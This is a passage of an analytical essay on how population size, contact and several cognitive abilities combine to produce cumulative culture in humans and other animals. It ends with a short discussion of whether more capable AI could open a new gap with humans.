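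The threshold near 0.5 comes partly from how the simulation is set up. Each event either removes a technique or, at best, adds one, so the stock cannot keep growing if more than half of the events are losses. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important factor. But the critical value does not apply directly to real species, and they note that nobody had measured how accurately different species transmit what they know.

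A low rate of loss doesn't guarantee take-off either. Lewis and Laland compared two sets of groups that both had a loss rate of 0.4, and assumed that groups with more techniques go through more events. The number of techniques levelled off below 80 when combination and modification had a joint probability of 0.3, but grew faster and faster, into the hundreds, when that probability was 0.5. This is probably because a group soon runs out of basic ideas to invent, and can then keep adding to its techniques only if it combines and modifies them faster than it loses them.

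### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, included the number of learners in his model. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fail to match that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation tries to copy the best of them.

1. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount *a*, the loss in copying.
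2. Learners' results vary, with a spread *b*. Henrich assumes a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. The best of *N* results from such a curve is on average *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant.
3. The new expert therefore differs from the old one by the second amount minus the first. If this repeats in every generation, the average skill moves by the same amount:

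> change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives the critical number of learners:

> *N** = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how hard the skill is to copy compared with how much learners vary.

| Difficulty, *a*/*b* | Critical number of learners |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,551 |
| 12 | about 91,000 |

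A population of 1,000 learners would slowly improve at a craft with a difficulty of 7 and slowly lose one with a difficulty of 8, even though its members would be equally intelligent in both cases. The table also shows that a larger population is a weak substitute for accuracy, because each extra point of difficulty requires 2.7 times as many learners.

Above the critical number, skill in this model improves by the same amount every generation, as long as *a* stays constant. If a better bow is also harder to copy, *a* grows as the bow improves, until the population is too small to sustain further progress. Skill then levels off at a higher plateau. Mesoudi and Thornton note that in some later models, learning becomes more demanding as culture accumulates because there is more to learn.

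Growth could continue if better techniques also increased the number of learners. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) describe a loop in which technology supports a larger population, which then produces more technology.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), about 4,000 people lived on the island in the eighteenth century. European visitors found a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

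Bone tools are the clearest evidence that Tasmanians lost techniques they once had. They were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Tasmanians probably also lost fitted winter clothing, which they may have sewn with bone tools. Over the same period their stone tools improved slightly. The model allows for this because an isolated population can fall below the critical number for complex skills while staying above the lower one for simple skills.

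The rest of the case is weaker. For many of the missing tools, such as boomerangs, Henrich can't tell whether the Tasmanians lost them or never developed them. Fish bones disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago, but they may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that not fishing on a coast full of fish would be just as puzzling. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that a simple toolkit was adequate for Tasmanian conditions. The warmer climate after the ice age might explain why people stopped sewing clothes, although the bone tools disappeared several thousand years later.

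In *Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* (2012), Krist Vaesen described the link between population and technology as widely accepted among evolutionary archaeologists and anthropologists. He and three colleagues then disputed this link in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that models like Henrich's make population size important only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the evidence.

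One of the doubtful conditions is that everybody copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. If every child copied only a parent, Henrich's equation would become

> change in average skill = −*a* + 0.577*b*,

and the number of other people would drop out of it altogether.

Henrich and several other modellers replied that people who first learn from their parents often go on to learn from experts, which is enough to make population size matter. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) also reject the criticism in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In their simulation, a tendency to learn from people other than one's parents may or may not evolve, and in some conditions it does. This partly answers the theoretical objection, but it doesn't establish how most Tasmanians learned to make tools.

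The evidence from living and recent societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds. Among hunter-gatherers, however, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the risk of running out of food predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population size did. Defenders of the models answer that the size of a named group is a poor measure of *N*, because hunter-gatherers also learn from their neighbours. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since researchers rarely know how many people were in contact.

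I think the Polar Inuit are better evidence than the Tasmanians that a population can lose techniques without becoming less intelligent, because they took up kayaks again as soon as visitors showed them how. Their case supports the general idea that a population with too few skilled teachers can lose techniques, but it doesn't test Henrich's formula, because an epidemic destroyed the knowledge suddenly instead of over many generations.

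### Contact between groups

The number of learners depends on contact as well as population. Adam Powell and colleagues (2009) divided Henrich's population into separate groups and found that more skill accumulated when the groups were denser or exchanged more migrants. In the equation, a thousand people in 20 equal groups that never meet count as 20 populations of 50. Each group could sustain skills with a difficulty of up to about 4.5, compared with about 7.5 for a single population of a thousand.

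More contact between people isn't always better, however. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate in larger or partially connected groups. If everyone sees everyone else's work, they may all adopt the same early solution. Groups that meet only occasionally can develop different solutions and combine them later. Combination was the most productive form of creativity in Lewis and Laland's main simulations.

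Contact between populations may help chimpanzees accumulate culture too. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram et al., 2024) compared the foraging techniques of chimpanzee populations across Africa with genetic traces of past migration between them. Some techniques need at most one tool, while others need a set, such as a stout stick to open a termite nest and a thin one to fish out the termites. Populations that shared complex tool sets tended to have genetic links, while simpler techniques also appeared in populations without such links. We would expect this if chimpanzees can reinvent the simple techniques but usually need a migrant to bring the complex ones.

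The study cannot show that migrants taught other chimpanzees to use tools. Genetically linked populations may have similar tools because they live in similar forests and hunt similar termites, though a shared habitat should affect simple tools as well as complex ones. If migration does spread complex tools, limited contact between populations has held chimpanzee culture back. But even the better-connected populations have only small sets of tools, so more contact has not been enough to make their culture accumulate rapidly.

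### Brains and culture growing together

In the models described so far, either minds stay the same while culture changes, or a single ability to copy spreads. Muthukrishna and colleagues let brains evolve along with culture. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, for 200,000 generations, or about 5 to 6 million years.

Each individual inherits a brain size and three tendencies: to learn from others instead of alone, to learn from adults other than its parent, and to pick knowledgeable adults to learn from. Its brain size limits how much knowledge it can hold. A larger brain raises the risk of death, while more knowledge lowers it, and groups with more knowledge can support more members. A larger brain is therefore useful only if there is enough knowledge to fill it, the circular dependence that Boyd and Richerson described.

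The simulated species mostly ended up in one of two states. The majority relied on individual learning, and a minority came to depend almost entirely on learning from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a culture as cumulative if someone with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge without learning from others. Four conditions made cumulative culture more likely.

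1. *Accurate transmission.* When everyone began as a social learner, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once learners acquired, on average, more than 85 per cent of what their model knew. When everyone began as an individual learner, which is more realistic, the required figure rose to nearly 100 per cent.
2. *Good individual learning, within limits.* If individuals learn very little alone, there is too little for others to copy. If they learn nearly everything alone, they have no need to copy.
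3. *Fairly equal numbers of offspring.* If the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the young, selection quickly favours large-brained individual learners. The population loses the variation that social learning needs in order to spread, and often dies out. A slight advantage for the knowledgeable worked better than either a large one or none.
4. *An environment that rewards knowledge.* Learning has to bring in enough food or safety to pay for a larger brain.

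Under the right conditions, knowledge supports larger groups and larger brains, larger groups hold more knowledge, and selection favours individuals who are better at learning it. The process can reverse if transmission becomes less accurate or there is less to learn, because the benefits of a large brain then no longer outweigh its disadvantages, and brains evolve to be smaller.

The figure of nearly 100 per cent is probably too strict for real animals. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they biased the model against social learning, because an individual that tried to learn socially could miss its second chance to learn. They also kept the accuracy of transmission fixed in each simulation, though they suspect that evolution would raise it. A more serious limitation for the question here is that the model cannot show whether several mental abilities had to improve separately. It combines the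 size, complexity and organisation of the brain into one number, and treats imitation, teaching and tolerance of others as parts of a single rate of transmission.

### Thresholds in minds and in populations

The number of learners, the contact between them and the share who can copy accurately are properties of a population. The loss in copying, *a*, depends on both individual minds and culture. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists joint attention, theory of mind and language among the abilities that may have made transmission more accurate early in human evolution. Later improvements came from culture, as people simplified techniques, discovered general principles and taught more deliberately. Schooling can therefore lower *a* for people whose brains are no different from those of their ancestors.

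In Henrich's formula, more learners can always make up for worse copying, so neither the number of learners nor copying accuracy has a fixed threshold. But as copying gets worse, the number of learners needed soon becomes unrealistic. If a technique had a difficulty of 8 for humans and 20 for chimpanzees, humans would need 1,674 learners to keep it, and chimpanzees would need about 270 million, roughly a thousand times the wild population. These difficulties are invented, because nobody has measured *a* and *b* for the two species. If the real gap is close to that large, no realistic amount of contact between groups would let chimpanzees keep such a technique.

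All living peoples can learn one another's techniques, so population and contact are better explanations than intelligence for why one society has kayaks or bone tools and another has lost them. A mental threshold probably separates humans from chimpanzees, while population thresholds affect how much a species past that point accumulates, and when. The mental threshold is for copying, keeping and combining techniques, each of which may depend on several abilities. A species could fall short because it remembers sequences poorly, has little interest in how others do things, or lacks a language to teach in.

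## How thresholds on several abilities combine

Whether one weakness is enough to keep a species from cumulative culture depends on whether its other abilities can make up for it.

### Three rules for the same two species

Suppose culture depends on five abilities. Species A scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 on them, and species B scores 6 on all five.

| Rule | Species A | Species B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
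| Average | 7.8 | 6 | A |
| Product | 19,683 | 7,776 | A |
| Every score above 5 | Fails on one | Passes on all | B |

An extra point raises an average by the same amount whichever ability gains it, but it raises a product more when it goes to a weaker ability. Raising A's 3 to 4 increases its product by a third, while raising a 9 to 10 increases it by a ninth. Even so, A's product is larger than B's unless A's weakest score falls below about 1.2. Under the conjunctive rule, neither raising the 3 to 4 nor raising all four 9s to 90 would change A's result.

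How abilities combine depends on the task. Food from different sources adds up, so a group that hunts badly can live on roots. In learning, the success rates at each stage multiply. If half of the young notice a technique and half of those copy it correctly, a quarter of them learn it. An Inuit seal hunter needed both a harpoon and warm clothes, and extra harpoons would not have made up for thin clothes.

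Multiplying scores also requires a scale with a true zero, which mental tests usually lack. If the real zero on these tests were at 2.9, four of A's scores would become 6.1 and one would become 0.1, while all of B's would become 3.1. The products would be 138 for A and 286 for B, so B would do better. The other two rules don't have this problem, because moving the zero lowers both averages by the same amount and the thresholds move with the scores.

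### Two routes to a sudden step

Under a conjunctive rule, a step occurs when a species acquires the last ability it was missing, but a step can also come from many small gains that multiply. Suppose the rate at which a population adds techniques is the product of six factors, such as how often people invent things, how many others watch them and how accurately those others copy. If each factor rises by 20 per cent, the rate almost triples, because 1.2⁶ is about 2.99. If the rate were the sum of the six factors, it would rise by only 20 per cent.

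Tripling a rate can turn a net loss into a net gain, even though the increase is not itself a sudden jump. If a population adds 0.4 techniques for every one it loses, its stock shrinks. After the six improvements, it adds 1.19 for every one it loses, so its stock grows. The population already had every ability beforehand, and none had to pass a threshold of its own.

If one ability explains human cultural dominance, humans should have something that other apes lack. If gains in many abilities multiplied together instead, humans should be better than other apes at many things but have few or no entirely new abilities. Most differences between humans and other apes appear to be of degree, which fits the second explanation better, although vocal imitation comes close to being an exception.

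### Why the last ability gets too much credit

In this example, the population starts out gaining 0.4 techniques for every one it loses. The first five improvements raise that to 0.995, just short of the 1 it needs, and the sixth takes it past 1. All six improvements are the same size, and the result would be the same in any order. But an observer would credit whichever came last, concluding, for example, that better copying made us human if copying improved last, or that social life did if the number of people watching improved last.

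A fairer test is to remove each improvement in turn and check whether the culture would still grow. Removing any one of the six brings the figure back to 0.995, so all six were equally necessary. Under a conjunctive rule, too, losing an old ability prevents take-off just as surely as never gaining the newest one.

The archaeological record is also biased toward abilities that leave durable objects. Hand-axes survive for a million years, while patience, tolerance and grammar leave only indirect traces, so the last change that archaeologists can see may not be the last that occurred.

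### When several abilities behave like one

Suppose there are six thresholds, and a fifth of all species pass each one. The number that pass all six depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated across species. The middle row of the table assumes scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between any two abilities | Species that pass all six | Species that pass exactly five |
|---|---|---|
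| 0 | 1 in 15,625 | 1 in 651 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 29 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | None |

If the correlation is perfect, a species that passes one threshold passes them all, and one axis is enough.

There are nearly 6,000 species of land mammals. If the abilities were independent, we would expect 0.4 species to pass all six thresholds, so finding exactly one would not be surprising. With a correlation of 0.5, about 110 species would pass, and with a perfect correlation, 1,200 would. But a supporter of the single-axis model can set the threshold higher, at a level that only one species in 6,000 reaches. Both models are therefore compatible with humans being the only culturally dominant species.

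Near misses are more informative. If the abilities are independent, there should be 24 species that fail on exactly one threshold for every species that passes them all. With a correlation of 0.5 there should be about two, and with a perfect correlation there should be none. Species share ancestors, so they are not fully independent cases, and nobody has agreed on a list of six abilities, let alone measured them all in thousands of species. Even so, the calculation is a reason to look for animals that clearly lack one of the abilities culture requires but have nearly all the others.

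Studies of primates suggest a correlation of very roughly 0.5 between a species' levels of ability in different domains. A single scale is therefore useful, but many species still have uneven abilities.

One reason abilities might rise together is that they share brain regions. A review of 1,469 brain-imaging studies, which Laland and Seed cite, found that a typical region of the human brain is active in about nine different kinds of task. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in language, but it also helps people prepare movements and imitate actions. A change that improved such a region could improve several abilities at once, even if selection had favoured only one of them.

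### What a unique combination explains

Laland and Seed argue that humans are unique in how their abilities combine, but a unique combination doesn't explain much by itself. Twenty traits that a species can either have or lack give over a million possible combinations, so almost every species could have one of its own. The combination helps explain culture only if the traits achieve something together that they could not achieve separately.

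Language is the best candidate for an ability that requires several others to combine. A speaker has to share attention with a listener, want to inform them, recognise that the listener has their own beliefs, and be able to think about things that are not present. Grammar also requires people to handle sequences nested inside other sequences. Language in turn makes these abilities more useful. For example, someone who can imagine tomorrow's hunt can plan it much better by discussing it with others.

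Laland and Seed describe such feedback on three timescales: a child's development, the history of a culture, and the joint evolution of genes and culture. They point out that distinctively human ways of using tools appear in children only after language does. We would expect this order if language helped children use tools, but a third ability that matures at the same age could also explain it.

Feedback makes the two models harder to tell apart. If every improvement in one ability raises the others, the abilities will rise together, as in the mutualism model of *g*, and a single score will predict them well. That score would summarise the feedback without causing it. Feedback also does not require a separate threshold for each ability. Laland and Seed think humans would have seemed less distinctive 50,000 years ago, and that each gain since then has helped to bring about others. Their account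 therefore supports a role for several abilities, but it is at least as consistent with gains that multiply as with a rule that every ability must pass its own threshold.

### Cooperative breeding and an ape's mind

*Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, 2009) proposes a shorter list, arguing that our ancestors combined an ape's mind with a motivation to help others that apes mostly lack.

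They trace this motivation to cooperative breeding, in which group members other than the parents help feed and look after the young. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, this occurs in 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals. Among primates, helpers provide much of the food only in humans and callitrichids, a group of small Central and South American monkeys that includes marmosets and tamarins. In humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of childcare after early infancy, averaged across many cultures, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*.

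The argument has four steps.

1. Great apes can work out some of what others want and know, but they use this ability mainly to compete.
2. Animals that help to raise one another's young become more tolerant and start to offer help unprompted. In experiments, marmosets gave food to other members of their group even when they got nothing themselves. Chimpanzees in similar experiments did not.
3. An animal that understands what another doesn't know, and also wants to help, has a reason to teach. It also has a reason to share information and to pursue goals jointly with others.
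4. Teaching and language then allow knowledge to accumulate.

The proposal sorts primates into four groups.

| | Mothers raise young mostly alone | Helpers share the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Monkey-like mind** | Macaques | Marmosets and tamarins |
| **Ape-like mind** | Chimpanzees and orangutans | Our ancestors |

Helpfulness on its own may improve only some abilities. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik report that callitrichids, which are helpful monkeys, do better than their more independent relatives, capuchins and squirrel monkeys, at social learning and at solving problems together, but no better at innovation, tool use or working memory. A lack of helpfulness may limit communication. Apes that have learned symbols from people use them mainly to ask for things, while young children also use words just to tell others something.

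The table also shows why the ability credited for human cultural dominance depends on which species we compare humans with. Humans stand out for their helpfulness when compared with chimpanzees, and for their reasoning when compared with marmosets. But the table can't establish that helpfulness and reasoning were enough. Only the human lineage had both, and living humans also differ from chimpanzees in many other ways, including having a brain three times as large.

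The link between shared care and helpfulness has some support. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* describes a comparison of 15 primate species in which the amount of shared care best explained how readily animals provided food for their group. But all the cooperative breeders in that comparison except humans were callitrichids, so the result could reflect something else about that family. The magpies also breed cooperatively and provided food for one another, which makes a coincidence less likely. They also show that helpfulness alone doesn't produce cumulative culture.

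*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016) disputes almost every part of the argument. It reports that wild callitrichids share food almost only with the young, usually after the young beg for it, and that social learning is less common in callitrichids than in capuchins. It also argues that cooperative breeding does not explain why some species teach. Meerkats and banded mongooses both breed cooperatively, but there is good evidence of teaching only in meerkats, whose prey includes dangerous scorpions.

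Another problem is that even if helpers save a mother energy, she could use it to have more young instead of young with larger brains. Callitrichids seem to have done this. They separated from their independently breeding relatives 20 to 22 million years ago, yet they have small brains for their size and produce more young than any other primates.

These objections are strong against the claim that cooperative breeding is enough to produce large brains or teaching, but weaker against the claim that it was one of several requirements. The mongooses illustrate how requirements might combine, since teaching appears where there are both helpers and prey that is hard to handle.

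Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, defend this weaker claim with a calculation. Primates with larger brains grow up more slowly and have young less often. They estimate that a species with brains larger than about 665 cubic centimetres would have too few young to survive if mothers received no help. Female gorillas' brains average 434 cubic centimetres, and women's average 1,213. Helpers let human mothers wean their children early, so nomadic foragers have children about 3.3 years apart.

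This gives cooperative breeding a specific threshold and a reason for it. The figure of 665 is an extrapolation, because no living ape comes close to it. The claim also predicts that earlier weaning and shared care came before the largest brains. Fossil teeth from australopithecines (early hominins with brains about the size of an ape's) and *Homo erectus* suggest this order.

### Three changes in how hominins lived

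Migliano and Vinicius also put social life first, but they divide the route to human culture into three stages.

| Hominins | Change in way of life | Change in culture |
|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines, more than 3 million years ago | Wider diet, probably with the social life of apes | Occasional stone tools |
| *Homo erectus*, from about 2 million years ago | More cooperation within groups, possibly teaching | Hand-axes and, later, control of fire |
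| Early *Homo sapiens*, from about 300,000 years ago | Families moving between camps, exchange between distant groups | Tools with several parts, and techniques combined in new ways |

One argument is that chimpanzees can copy accurately but seldom get the chance, because low-ranking animals cannot safely watch a dominant one up close. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer sees over 300. Present-day hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, so they keep meeting people with different skills.

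Such contact helps people combine techniques. Migliano and Vinicius give the example of workshops from about 100,000 years ago in which people processed ochre, a mineral pigment. By then, people had controlled fire for at least 680,000 years and made pigments for more than 200,000. In the workshops, they combined techniques like these and used materials from several sources.

Splitting knowledge between people also reduces what each has to remember. One BaYaka population in the Congo used 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. This is a compensatory rule between people, because one person's knowledge makes up for gaps in another's. So a population can pass a threshold that none of its members could pass alone.

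The first stage seems to fit a conjunctive rule, because a better diet brought little new culture while social life stayed the same. The later stages fit it less well, because each brought a substantial improvement of its own, as we would expect if gains multiply. Bonobos also show that tolerance alone isn't enough, since they get on better with neighbouring groups than chimpanzees do but use tools less. Migliano and Vinicius reply that bonobos still have dominance hierarchies and that males stay in the group they were born in.

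In their account, improved mental abilities were largely a result of the new way of life. Once people lived in large, connected groups, natural selection favoured those who were better at copying, teaching and talking. A species is much more likely to meet a long list of requirements if meeting the first makes the others likely to follow. If a fifth of species met the first of six requirements, and each of the other five then followed with a probability of 80 per cent, about 1 species in 15 would meet all six. If the six were independent and a fifth of species met each one, only 1 in 15,625 would.

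The order of events is the weakest part of the account. Archaeologists can infer networks from obsidian that people carried more than 160 kilometres, but they cannot observe who was allowed to watch whom. Migliano and Vinicius themselves think language probably helped create the larger networks of *Homo sapiens*. If so, a mental ability was partly a cause of the social change, not only a result of it.

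### What would refute a list of abilities

Cantlon and Piantadosi object that lists of adaptations can explain anything, which is a fair objection when a list grows after the fact. A list needs at most ten entries to exclude ten species without cumulative culture, such as hands to rule out whales and teaching to rule out crows. A single scale has the same weakness if "intelligence" comes to mean whatever humans turn out to have more of.

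The remedy is to fix the list and the thresholds first, and then look for observations that would count against them.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every ability on the list is necessary | A population's culture takes off without one of them |
| The abilities are sufficient together | A species has them all, with ample time and opportunity, but its culture levels off |
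| Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another | Populations far below one threshold take off because they are strong elsewhere |
| The abilities are separate | Species that pass one threshold nearly always pass the rest |
| Shared care had to come before very large brains | Fossils show the reverse order |

Some abilities that might have been required have already turned out to be unnecessary, such as vocal imitation, which sign languages do not need, and exact number words, which the Pirahã do without.

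Children could solve the three-stage puzzle box without having instruction, gifts and others to copy all at once, which is also evidence against a simple rule that requires all three together.

Experiments could distinguish the rules more directly by supplying two kinds of help separately and then together. Suppose 5 per cent of chimpanzees learn a technique without help, and either a skilled demonstrator or a more tolerant group alone would raise this to 10 per cent. With both, 15 per cent should learn if the effects add, and 20 per cent if they multiply. If both are strictly necessary, neither should help without the other. Such an experiment would show how abilities and conditions combine in learning one technique, but no experiment on apes could last long enough to produce take-off.

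Thornton and colleagues make a similar demand of the cooperative breeding hypothesis. They say it is unclear whether the hypothesis predicts larger brains, greater ability or only better performance, and whether it applies to all animals, to primates or just to humans. They ask for a mathematical model with explicit assumptions. The threshold of 665 cubic centimetres partly meets this demand, because a primate with a brain above that size and no helpers would refute it.

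### Whether abler minds would gain a second step

If our ancestors became dominant by passing one or more thresholds, more capable minds, including machines, might pass others. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, doubts that this would produce another jump of the same kind. He attributes human power mainly to accumulated culture, and he thinks the start of that accumulation was a one-time change that accumulating culture somewhat faster would not repeat. He thinks an AI slightly better than people would contribute to the human economy, like a brilliant professor who is easy to copy, rather than found its own civilization.

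Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, think a new gap could open between machines and humans. In an online supplement to the book, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that intelligence is not one quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they argue that the same is true of animal intelligence, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees. They see no reason for the obstacles to further progress to lie close to the human level, since machines do not share all the limits of biological brains.

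Their reply shows that a large gap is possible even with many dimensions, since both a conjunctive rule and a product can produce one, but it does not show that there is another threshold above us. Barnett is right that a culture that already keeps growing cannot begin to do so a second time, but a difference in speed could still matter a great deal. Over a century, knowledge that grows by 1 per cent a year multiplies by 2.7, while knowledge that grows by 3 per cent a year multiplies by 19.

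If people could learn and use what the machines discovered, faster machines would speed up a shared culture, as Barnett expects. If they could not, or if the machines did not share their knowledge, a wide gap could open between people and machines without any second threshold.
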